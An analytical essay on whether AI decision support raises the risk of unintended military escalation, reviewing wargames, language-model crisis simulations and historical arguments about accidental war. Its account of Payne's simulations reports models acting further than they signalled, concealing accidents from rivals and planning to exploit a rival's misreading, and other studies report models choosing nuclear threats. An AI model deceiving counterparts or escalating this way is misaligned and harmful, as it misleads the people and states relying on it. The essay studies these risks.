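*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, used to explore what happens when both sides in a conflict rely on machines. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia between China and the United States and its allies, including Japan. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. China left many battlefield decisions to AI but still had people aboard its ships and submarines. The American and Japanese side kept people in charge of decisions and sent mostly unmanned machines to the front.

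The Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game turn by turn. The United States opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser. The attack had little effect because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.

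China's players responded with a submarine campaign, which sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and later shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting the submarines. Nobody had died up to this point. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew aboard. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew after taking casualties. China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next if the game had continued.

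RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are at risk, and most likely when the roles are reversed. The disadvantage of the safer arrangement was that it left China to choose when to escalate.

The sequence of moves supports the conclusion about misunderstanding more clearly than the one about speed. The fully automatic missile defences provoked nothing. The turning points were a blockade that made no sense to the other side and a series of attacks on unmanned craft, which China's players may have considered low-risk because no one was aboard. The allies then chose to sink the submarine. The foundation attributes the escalation to machine behaviour that was hard to understand and to the low psychological barrier to attacking an unmanned target.

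RAND calls the study exploratory. A single game's outcome depends on who plays it, and without a second game in which the same players faced the same crisis without AI, nobody can say how much of the escalation came from the machines. An article in War on the Rocks argues that wargames are meant to produce insights about decisions and risks, and that seeking numerical rigour from them misunderstands the method. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong similarly describes a good game as one that raises questions and leads to new ideas. The single destroyer met that standard by suggesting that an AI's move could fail as a signal because the other side cannot tell what the move is for.

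### A Taiwan crisis with an AI adviser

People slowed down when the AI only advised them. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, based on a scenario in which China had blockaded Taiwan. The participants were experts on technology and the region, not serving leaders. The organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military moves and explain the likely consequences.

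The experts immediately asked how the assistant worked. They wanted to know the reasons for its recommendations before trusting it, and to compare its advice with that of the specialists in the room. They treated its advice as one input among several. The workshop also considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Checking such a video would take time, and meanwhile public anger might already be pushing Washington towards a tougher response.

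This delay could let an adversary take the initiative, as China did in RAND's game. But it also gives people time to find mistakes, and Chivvis and Kavanagh think an assistant that challenged the group's assumptions could be worth the wait. One participant raised the opposite risk, comparing the AI to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If everyone assumes the adviser knows best, they may agree quickly and keep their doubts to themselves.

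In one version of the scenario, intelligence indicated that China had handed decisions to an AI system, perhaps to show that it would not back down. The experts then found it very hard to judge China's intentions, because a risky move might be a deliberate policy or a software fault. Chivvis and Kavanagh also cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accident that killed Americans when it involved an adversary's AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only a human operator.

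The workshop is weak evidence about how a president would behave. The assistant was hypothetical, no missiles were coming, and the participants had never used it before. People who had used such a tool every day for two years, and had usually found it right, would probably ask fewer questions. Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend training officials to learn where these systems fail and to use them quickly when time is short. Training for speed could reduce the caution that the experts in their workshop showed.

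## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

Researchers can rerun a simulated crisis many times, which is impossible with a real one. Since 2024, several groups have published experiments in which large language models run imaginary states or advise a president. The results show how much the models' choices vary and some of the things that change them. They provide less evidence on whether a small error grows as two sides react to each other, because hardly any of the experiments changed one small thing and followed its effects from turn to turn.

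Some of the variation between runs comes from how language models generate text. A model chooses one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and its "temperature" setting controls how random each choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely word. At 1, a common default, it sometimes picks less likely words, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge by chance alone.

### Eight simulated nations

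Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, built a game with eight invented nations that had conflicting aims. In each game, one language model ran all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Another model then summarised the consequences, and each nation received the summary the next day. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

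Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear escalation. A day's escalation score is the average of the eight nations' totals. All five models escalated at first. The average also rose from the start to the end of the 14 days in every combination of model and scenario, though most of these increases were too small to rule out chance. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10 to 26 in the calm scenario, and it took about one nuclear action per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took none. The worst results came from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear.

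In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that predicted these jumps. The scale partly explains them, because a nuclear action adds 7.5 points to the eight-nation average and a non-nuclear violent action adds 3.5, so a single decision can visibly raise the score. But GPT-4 took no violent actions in the calm world, so its jumps there must have come from milder actions that happened to fall on the same day.

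The researchers also tried seven changes to the instructions and ran ten games for each change with each model. For example, they removed the nations' goals or shared history, or told the models that a nuclear strike on their nation would shut them down permanently. None of the changes significantly altered the average escalation score, although GPT-3.5 took fewer violent actions when it had no goals.

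Two of the changes are relevant to feedback. One stopped the nations from sending messages, and the other hid the list of past actions from them. If the nations had been escalating mainly in response to each other, either change might have reduced the escalation, but neither clearly did. This is only weak evidence against feedback, because the nations still read the daily summary and ten games are enough to detect only a large effect. Military strength also rose steadily in every scenario, which the researchers describe as an arms race. As with Richardson's figures from before 1914, steady growth on all sides could mean that the nations were reacting to each other or that they would have armed anyway.

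### A few words that reduced escalation

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the calm version of the game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried simple ways to restrain it, running ten games for each.

| Change | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | 5.9 |
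| Ask for private notes on balancing aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.6 |
| Ask for private notes on ways to de-escalate | 2.8 |

In the original game, each nation wrote private thoughts about its situation before acting. The most effective instruction was to write about de-escalation strategies instead, which cut the average score by 57%. The full instructions were about 1,800 words long, so changing a very small part of the text had a large effect. But the new words gave the model a goal, and a short order can also change what a human officer does. The changes that Rivera and colleagues tried mostly altered the background without giving the model a goal.

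The temperature results come closest to a test for chaos. At a temperature of 0.01, chance has almost no influence on word choice, yet the ten games produced scores from about 1 to 5. Tiny differences may have grown over 14 days of interaction, or another part of the program may have varied between games. Elbaum and Panter did not set out to separate these explanations.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence supports only the claim that settings and instructions can make one small model less escalatory. The game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A model that always looks for ways to de-escalate could give bad advice when the opponent treats concessions as weakness, as in Jervis's deterrence model.

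### Asking the same question twice

A staff officer is more likely to ask a language model for advice than to let it make a country's decisions. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models what an American president should do during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The models answered in free-form text, which is hard to compare because two answers can give the same advice in different words.

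Their inconsistency score is based on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A smaller language model first turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. A program then finds the closest match in the second text for each word of the first, and averages the similarities to get *R*. Matching in the other direction gives *P*. The program combines the two and subtracts the result from 1:

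inconsistency = 1 − 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If *R* is 0.5 and *P* is 0.6, for example, the inconsistency is about 0.45. The researchers also rescale the similarity to run from about 0 to 1. Identical texts have an inconsistency of 0, and unrelated ones about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers altered sample texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ in meaning.

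In each trial, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same question and averaged the score over all 190 pairs of answers. All five models scored well above the level that rewording alone would explain. The researchers then set the temperature to 0 for the four OpenAI models and asked the same question in 20 different wordings. The answers became more consistent but still differed in meaning about as much as answers to an identical question at a temperature of 0.2. Small changes in wording can therefore change the advice even when there is almost no randomness in how the models generate answers.

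The score doesn't measure how dangerous the difference between two answers is. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, among the highest values, although both plans were cautious. The first recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline to Beijing, $200 million to speed up automated defences for the ships, and permission to use flares and other non-lethal means. Advice also became more consistent after the researchers added an incident in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, probably because there were fewer sensible ways to respond.

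In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models choose dangerous options when asked the same question repeatedly. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the framing and the country the model was advising, and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force, with the options in random order.

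The models chose a nuclear option in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Almost all of these choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. The table shows how often the models changed their answers to the same escalation question.

| Model | All five answers the same | Answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
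| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

For about a quarter of the questions, asking again could therefore change whether the answer recommended threatening nuclear war. Most of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from questions on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't make a model safe.

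The longer a crisis lasts, the more chances a rare recommendation has to appear. Suppose that software recommends a nuclear threat in 8% of consultations, independently each time. A leader who consults it ten times has a 57% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. If the rate is 23% instead of 8%, the chance rises to 93%. These figures are illustrative, because real recommendations would depend on how the crisis developed.

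Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the framing. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of these differences may be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if State A used such a model to predict an adversary's actions, the same tendency could make some adversaries look more dangerous than others in an identical situation. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by about four to eight percentage points for three models and had no significant effect on the other five.

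The benchmark has no human comparison, so nobody knows how consistently experts would answer the same question five times. The format also excludes some of the most useful responses, such as asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

### Human experts and a misfire

Rivera and colleagues say their models were less cautious than people tend to be in similar wargames, citing work by their co-author Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargame researcher. Comparisons between different games are not very reliable, but Schneider also helped to run an experiment in which experts and models faced the same crisis. For this experiment, reported in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, intelligence, the military or academia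 and divided them into 48 teams.

The teams advised the American president on a confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first round, they recommended when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and that it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. They then planned a response to a Chinese government that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played the same game 80 times, with a single model simulating a whole team.

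The researchers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training, but neither significantly affected the human teams' choices, whereas China's attitude did. The three models reacted in much the same way, except that GPT-3.5 also responded to the crew's training. In this game at least, players paid more attention to what the adversary seemed to want than to how reliable their own technology was.

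The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. Other choices depended on details of the instructions. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing listed the president's priorities, even though these included avoiding escalation, along with protecting American lives and limiting damage to the carrier group. The models also became more aggressive when they first had to write out a discussion among the team members. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, while GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

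In these written discussions, the simulated team members rarely disagreed. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony", and it persisted even when the instructions emphasised that the players had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. Using a model to simulate a whole team could therefore remove the disagreement through which real advisers catch mistakes.

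Among the human teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first round, 65% acted aggressively after the misfire. The figures were 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error. Because every team faced the misfire, the results cannot show whether it caused this shift. The first-round decisions also had no effect on what happened in the second round. The game tested how people and models respond to a scripted accident, and neither side could react to the other's real choices.

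### Accidents that only one side knows about

The teams in that experiment knew that their own weapon had misfired. In a real crisis, the other side would have to decide whether the shots were deliberate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built this problem into a game between two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns.

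On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation and predicted each other's next move. Each then produced a signal stating what it intended to do and an action, which could be different. The two sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

Payne could measure deception because the simulation separated signals from actions. GPT-5.2 did roughly what it had announced on 75% of its turns, Claude on 72% and Gemini on 50%. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at the lower levels of the escalation ladder, but most of its actions in the upper nuclear range went further than it had announced.

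The program also simulated accidents. When a leader chose nuclear signalling or any action above it, the program sometimes replaced that choice with an action one to three steps higher. The chance of this was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the leader had rated the risk of miscalculation. The leader learned that the change was unintended, but the rival saw only the higher action.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, mainly because of the rules. A side that makes 20 moves at those levels, each with a 10% chance of an accident, has an 88% chance of at least one. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as limited to military targets in the disputed territory, but the program applied an accident that moved the order up three steps, to all-out nuclear war. In another game, an accident turned a final warning into all-out war. Gemini chose strategic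 nuclear war once. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 also "chose" it, but the main text makes clear that it never did.

No model told its rival that an accident was unintended, although the program prompted the models to consider doing so. Some wrote that keeping quiet gave them an advantage. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its rival probably now overestimated Gemini's willingness to take risks, and it planned to exploit this. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. GPT-5.2 responded to one of Claude's accidents by noting a "consistent escalation bias" and unreliable signals.

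Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute what others do to their character instead of their circumstances. But the rivals had good reason to suspect intent. Suppose a state deliberately goes further than it signaled in 60 of every 100 nuclear-level moves, roughly as Claude did, and accidents affect 10% of its moves. Accidents would push four of the other 40 moves beyond the signal, so only four of the 64 moves that exceeded it, or about 6%, would be purely accidental. If the state deliberately exceeded its signal in only ten moves, accidents would explain nine of 19, or about 47%. A state that usually does what it signals can therefore much more easily convince a rival that an escalation was an accident.

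The evidence for how rivals reacted comes from quotations of the models' written reasoning. Payne does not compare rivals' actions after an accident with their actions after an equally severe deliberate act, and he ran no games without accidents. The experiment shows how an accident can be mistaken for a decision and that the models did nothing to correct the mistake, but it cannot show how much further the crises escalated as a result.

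### Deadlines and different opponents

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, victory went to whichever held more territory. Half of these 12 games ended in an outright win more than two turns before the deadline. The two sets of games had very different results. (The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against itself.)

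| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually stopped at deploying nuclear weapons and lost. With a deadline, its highest level of escalation was typically close to a final warning before a full nuclear strike. In the game with the three-step accident, it acted with restraint for 18 turns and then ordered nuclear strikes on the 19th. Gemini, which had studied its record, had predicted conventional attacks. This looks like a threshold, because GPT-5.2 held back until waiting meant certain defeat. Testing it only in open-ended games would have led to the wrong conclusion about how it would act during a missile warning, when a president may have a few minutes to decide.

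The deadline may not have been the only cause, because deadlines came with stories, some of which encouraged escalation. In one, the leaders were told that whichever side struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the story.

The rules also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. This may reflect how the models reason, but a player who knows that restraint loses territory has little reason to concede. In Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, by contrast, both men are better off if nobody shoots. The often-quoted finding that 95% of games involved tactical nuclear use may overstate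 actual use, because it counts every action from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the higher steps on the ladder are threats.

Three games based on the same story give the most useful evidence on interaction. In the story, allies were watching to see whether each leader would back down. Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base in 19 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. These results fit the concept of loop gain, which depends on how strongly both sides react, so a restrained player can keep it low only if the other side is restrained too. But each pairing played only one game, so chance could explain some of the difference.

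### Playing a leader and advising one

A model that plays a leader acts directly on its own choices, whereas a model that plays an adviser gives its recommendations to a person first. In the games run by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, the models' choices took effect without a person intervening.

Even modest human restraint could change the outcome. Suppose the software on each side recommends a response 1.1 times as strong as the other side's last move. If both leaders follow the advice exactly, the loop gain is 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21, and the crisis grows. If each leader responds with only 80% of the recommended strength, each response is 0.88 times as strong as the move before it, the loop gain is about 0.77, and the crisis dies down. A simulation without people could therefore show a spiral that real leaders would have stopped. It could also miss one that they would have made worse,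 for example by demanding revenge for deaths that the model represents only as a number.

The assigned role also influences a model's answers. Payne's instructions described the leader of the second state as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, whichever model played the part. Gemini was partly following these instructions when it described its unpredictability as a tool. A model used as an adviser would have different instructions, and probably access to intelligence reports and other software. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing such systems as people will use them, because the setup may change their behaviour.

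*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) distinguishes chatbots that advise people, systems that suggest military options but cannot carry them out, and agents that act on their own. The study is meant to reveal risks in systems that suggest options, but its models act as agents. Across 90 simulated crises, the average level of civilian harm they accepted, measured on a scale of simulated casualties, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A single-question test would miss this drift. Commanders who reviewed each option might stop it, or they might also come to accept more harm.

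The existing experiments therefore each leave out part of the situation that matters most. Those in which models react to each other over many turns include no people, while those that ask models for advice include no adversary who responds. None put human leaders with AI advisers on both sides of a crisis, planted a false report in half of the games and checked several turns later whether those games had become more violent than the others. Jensen and colleagues list as a next step research on how people and models interact over several turns.

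Companies have long since replaced the models from the 2024 studies and have released newer ones than those tested by Payne and by Jensen and colleagues. GPT-3.5's occasional nuclear attacks in 2024 and the frequent nuclear threats of 2026 don't establish a trend, because the games, the rules and the meaning of victory changed along with the models. To measure a trend, researchers would have to run the same game with each new model.

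## Does AI support make unexpected escalation more likely?

Since no experiment has settled the question, the case that AI support raises the risk rests on an argument. It has four premises:

1. Crises between armed rivals are interactively complex and tightly coupled.
2. AI advice adds hidden interactions to them or removes slack.
3. Safeguards cannot catch every error that results.
4. An adversary who sees an act but not its cause may respond as if someone had meant it.

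If all four are true, AI advice can lead to escalation that neither side expected. Such escalation may not become more likely overall, though, because AI may also prevent mistakes that people would otherwise have made. Suppose people make ten serious errors in a crisis and one in 100 gets past every check, for an average of 0.1 uncaught errors per crisis. AI prevents four of the ten but adds three of its own, which are harder to recognise, so one in 20 gets through. Total errors fall from ten to nine, but the average number of uncaught errors rises to 0.21. If people could catch the new errors as easily as the old ones, the average would fall to 0.09. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real crisis.

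### Do wars start by accident?

The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey looked for wars that began by accident, without any government choosing them, and found hardly any. If crises were as tightly coupled as nuclear plants, such wars should sometimes have happened. Rationale Magazine's *Blainey's 'quiet classic' on war and peace* discusses the 2025 update of his 1973 book, *The Causes of War*. After studying nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth, Blainey concluded that governments do intend to go to war, but often do not intend the war's length, its bloodiness or their own defeat. The Sydney Institute's *The Paradoxes of War* summarises his view that the leaders of 1914 knew what they were doing, but underestimated how much the outcome depended on chance.

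In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, former White House officials Pottinger and Turpin (2024) apply Blainey's conclusion to the United States and China. An American warplane bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both incidents, but neither created a serious possibility of war. Pottinger and Turpin argue that a mishap can give a government a pretext for a war it already wants, but cannot cause one.

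Political scientists have raised similar doubts. In *The problem with accidental war*, Quackenbush (2023) objects that theories of deterrence, bargaining and spirals still rely on the idea of accidental war, although recent research suggests that even the First World War began with deliberate choices. A false warning would be most likely to cause a pre-emptive war, which a state starts because it believes the other side is about to attack. In a 1995 article, Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

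How much these findings weaken the argument about AI depends partly on what counts as an accident. Blainey considers a war deliberate if someone decided to fight, so a president who strikes because software misclassified an exercise as an attack has started a deliberate war. Most writers on escalation would call that war accidental. They would probably say the same about Mukden, a Chinese city that Japanese troops seized in 1931 without permission from Tokyo before taking the rest of Manchuria. Blainey accepts that this was a rare case of soldiers acting on their own, but he does not consider the war accidental. His survey therefore provides little evidence of how often leaders decide to fight because of bad information.

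Reiter's count is harder to answer because it includes wars that leaders chose out of a mistaken fear of attack. It suggests that such fear rarely leads to war by itself. But most of the period he studied came before nuclear missiles, when a government that doubted a warning could usually wait a day or two for more news.

AI could also contribute to war under Blainey's own explanation. He thinks leaders go to war when they are optimistic about winning quickly, and that anything that increases this optimism is a cause of war. Software that ranks plans and predicts their results could make leaders more optimistic, for example by treating an adversary's early losses as a sign of collapse, or less optimistic by showing how a plan might fail. A war that began because of such optimism would be deliberate, but its scale could still surprise both sides.

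Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military timetables dragged Europe into war in 1914, but in *History Teaches* he also rejects the view that wars happen simply because an aggressor decides to start one. He sees war as the outcome of a political process in which each side reacts to the other, sometimes over years. He quotes his teacher Raymond Sontag, who argued that Hitler meant his diplomatic moves before 1939 to prepare for a distant trial of strength, but that they led instead to a world war he "had no thought of starting" at the outset.

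If Trachtenberg is right, leaders can choose to go to war even though nobody expected war when the crisis began. AI errors would then matter more for how they influence what leaders believe they are reacting to than for triggering war directly. The comparison with a nuclear plant fits a missile warning, where leaders have minutes to decide, much better than the weeks of diplomacy that usually come before a war.

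### The case that AI makes crises safer

The main experimental challenge to the claim that AI is destabilising comes from CSIS. In *Algorithmic Stability*, its researchers object that earlier warnings relied on literature reviews, invented scenarios and illustrative wargames, and often ignored the possibility that better information calms a crisis. In early 2023 they ran two wargames as a randomised experiment with 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security.

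The players advised Green State, which had a treaty to defend a small country, Orange State, against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. Both groups of players received the same briefing, except that only one was told how far Purple had adopted AI. Purple's scripted moves escalated over three rounds, from a territorial dispute to missile strikes on two of Orange's bases, and then to conventional attacks on Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields.

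In the first round, both groups looked for ways to calm the crisis and mostly combined diplomacy with other kinds of pressure. The groups' choices did not differ significantly in how escalatory they were. Later, players in the two groups also did not differ significantly in how likely they thought their military responses were to lead to nuclear use. The researchers concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it.

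The experiment cannot support such a broad conclusion. It varied what players knew about a rival's AI, but did not test what happens when players receive AI advice themselves. It also had only about 15 people in each group. At that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, such as 30% of one group making a choice and 80% of the other. AI could have raised the risk considerably without researchers detecting it.

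One difference was statistically significant. After Purple's large-scale attack, players who did not know about its AI chose more aggressive conventional strikes, hoping to shock Purple into stopping. Uncertainty about a rival's software may therefore cause escalation even if the software works perfectly. But the researchers reported at least six comparisons, and six independent tests at the 5% significance level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck.

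The players' discussions include a clearer example of a hidden interaction. Attacks on communications are normally meant to weaken an enemy. Some players realised that such an attack could also cut Purple's AI off from new information and leave Purple's leaders with outdated advice during a war. Without AI, the attack might also leave the leaders poorly informed, but they would be more likely to know it.

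The CSIS researchers also argue that software trained on past events is likely to be slow to predict war, because wars are rare. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), however, identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to ensuring AI is safe for nuclear decision-making. A system that had learned that war almost never happens might ignore a real attack or mistake unusual activity in a crisis for the start of a war.

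Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler make a more promising case. They think AI could help leaders see how their own actions look to a frightened adversary, an ability Wheeler and Ken Booth had earlier called "security dilemma sensibility". In the Richardson example, two states with reaction strengths of 0.8 each settle at 5 units of arms. If an AI adviser of this kind persuaded State A to reduce its reaction strength to 0.6, A would settle at 3.1 units and B at 3.5. The adviser could therefore lower arms levels on both sides even if State B had no AI.

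This benefit depends on the adversary mainly wanting to be safe, as in Jervis's spiral model. It also depends on governments choosing to build such a system. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy puts speed first, and software that prompts leaders to pause and consider the other side's fears would slow them down. Holmes and Wheeler make a good case for what AI could do, but its effect on the risk of escalation will depend on which systems militaries buy and how they use them.

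### How good a safeguard is human judgement?

Safeguards almost certainly cannot catch every error, but that is also true in crises without AI. Objectors can reply that safeguards only have to stop the errors that would lead to war, and that in nuclear crises they always have. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses a related objection, that people rather than machines make the decision that matters.

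The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin think human judgement gets too much credit. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an October article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that existing AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation spirals and overwhelming decision-makers with information. In an earlier book chapter, they explained that people can reason carefully but mostly rely on fast, intuitive reactions, which may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons.

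*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports evidence for some of these blind spots from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Several psychological effects increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strongly punitive attitudes. One was psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. People who opposed nuclear weapons also became more willing to accept their use as projected American military deaths rose.

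A decision-support system could produce this kind of projection. If it overestimated American casualties, it might change a leader's mind about using nuclear weapons without recommending their use, and a reviewer who looked only for dangerous recommendations would miss the error. AI could plausibly amplify a human weakness in this way, but the experiments tested only for the weakness, not whether AI amplifies it. The participants were also members of the public, who do not have a president's advisers or responsibilities.

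The two sides agree about more than their titles suggest. The CSIS researchers also think the danger probably lies in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis, rather than in using algorithms to analyse intelligence. Keating (2026) similarly argues in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the pitfalls remain when a human makes the final decision. The remaining dispute is whether AI advice weakens the human check. The studies of automation bias suggest that it can, though probably less for trained people who can see the evidence for themselves.

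### Would an adversary think it was deliberate?

The models in Payne's games treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents in the games could only make an action more violent, while real mistakes might also make one milder. This is a fair criticism of any estimate of how often accidents lead to war, but it matters less here because an adversary still has to interpret the violent accidents even if milder ones also happen.

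People may make the same mistake as the models. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) describes two biases that lead people to underestimate the risk of accidents. Leaders tend to overestimate their control over events and to see adversaries as more centralised and coordinated than they are. A leader with both biases would expect to be able to stop a crisis at any point and would assume that everything the other side did was planned. If faulty AI advice led the other side to move its missiles, the leader would probably look for a political reason.

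But a government that believes an act was deliberate does not always retaliate. After the Belgrade bombing, American officials blamed outdated maps. The Chinese government publicly rejected that explanation but did not respond with force. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) describes similar restraint after clearly intentional acts. An Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and Iran launched a massive drone and missile attack on Israel that April. Neither led to a full-scale war at the time. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 does not contradict this, since they chose to start it.

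These cases show that for a crisis to escalate, an adversary must not only misread an act but also decide that force is worth the consequences or that waiting is too dangerous. The Chinese government had no reason in 1999 to expect an American attack on China, so it lost little by waiting. A government that saw missiles leaving their garrisons in a nuclear crisis, and feared losing its own missiles to a first strike, would risk losing much more by waiting.

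AI could also make an honest explanation harder to believe. If a government blamed its software, a rival could not check the claim, and a government that had meant to escalate would have reason to say the same thing. Even an explanation that the rival believed might not prevent retaliation. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiment suggests this, because people were more willing to retaliate for an accident when it involved an AI-enabled weapon.

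### Losing control on purpose

The argument so far assumes that governments want to stay in control, but Thomas Schelling pointed out that a state can sometimes gain by giving up some of its control. A rival who can retaliate will find it hard to believe a threat to start a nuclear war, because carrying it out would be suicidal, but easier to believe a threat to do something that might get out of hand. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and compared it to two mountain climbers tied together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both, until the other gives in.

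Suppose State B would lose 1 unit by giving in to State A's threat and 50 units in a war. If standing firm carries a 1% chance of war, B's expected loss is 0.5, so it stands firm. At 5%, the expected loss is 2.5, so B gives in. State A has to run the same risk of war for its threat to work, and if it creates a 5% chance of war in ten separate crises, the chance of at least one war is about 40%.

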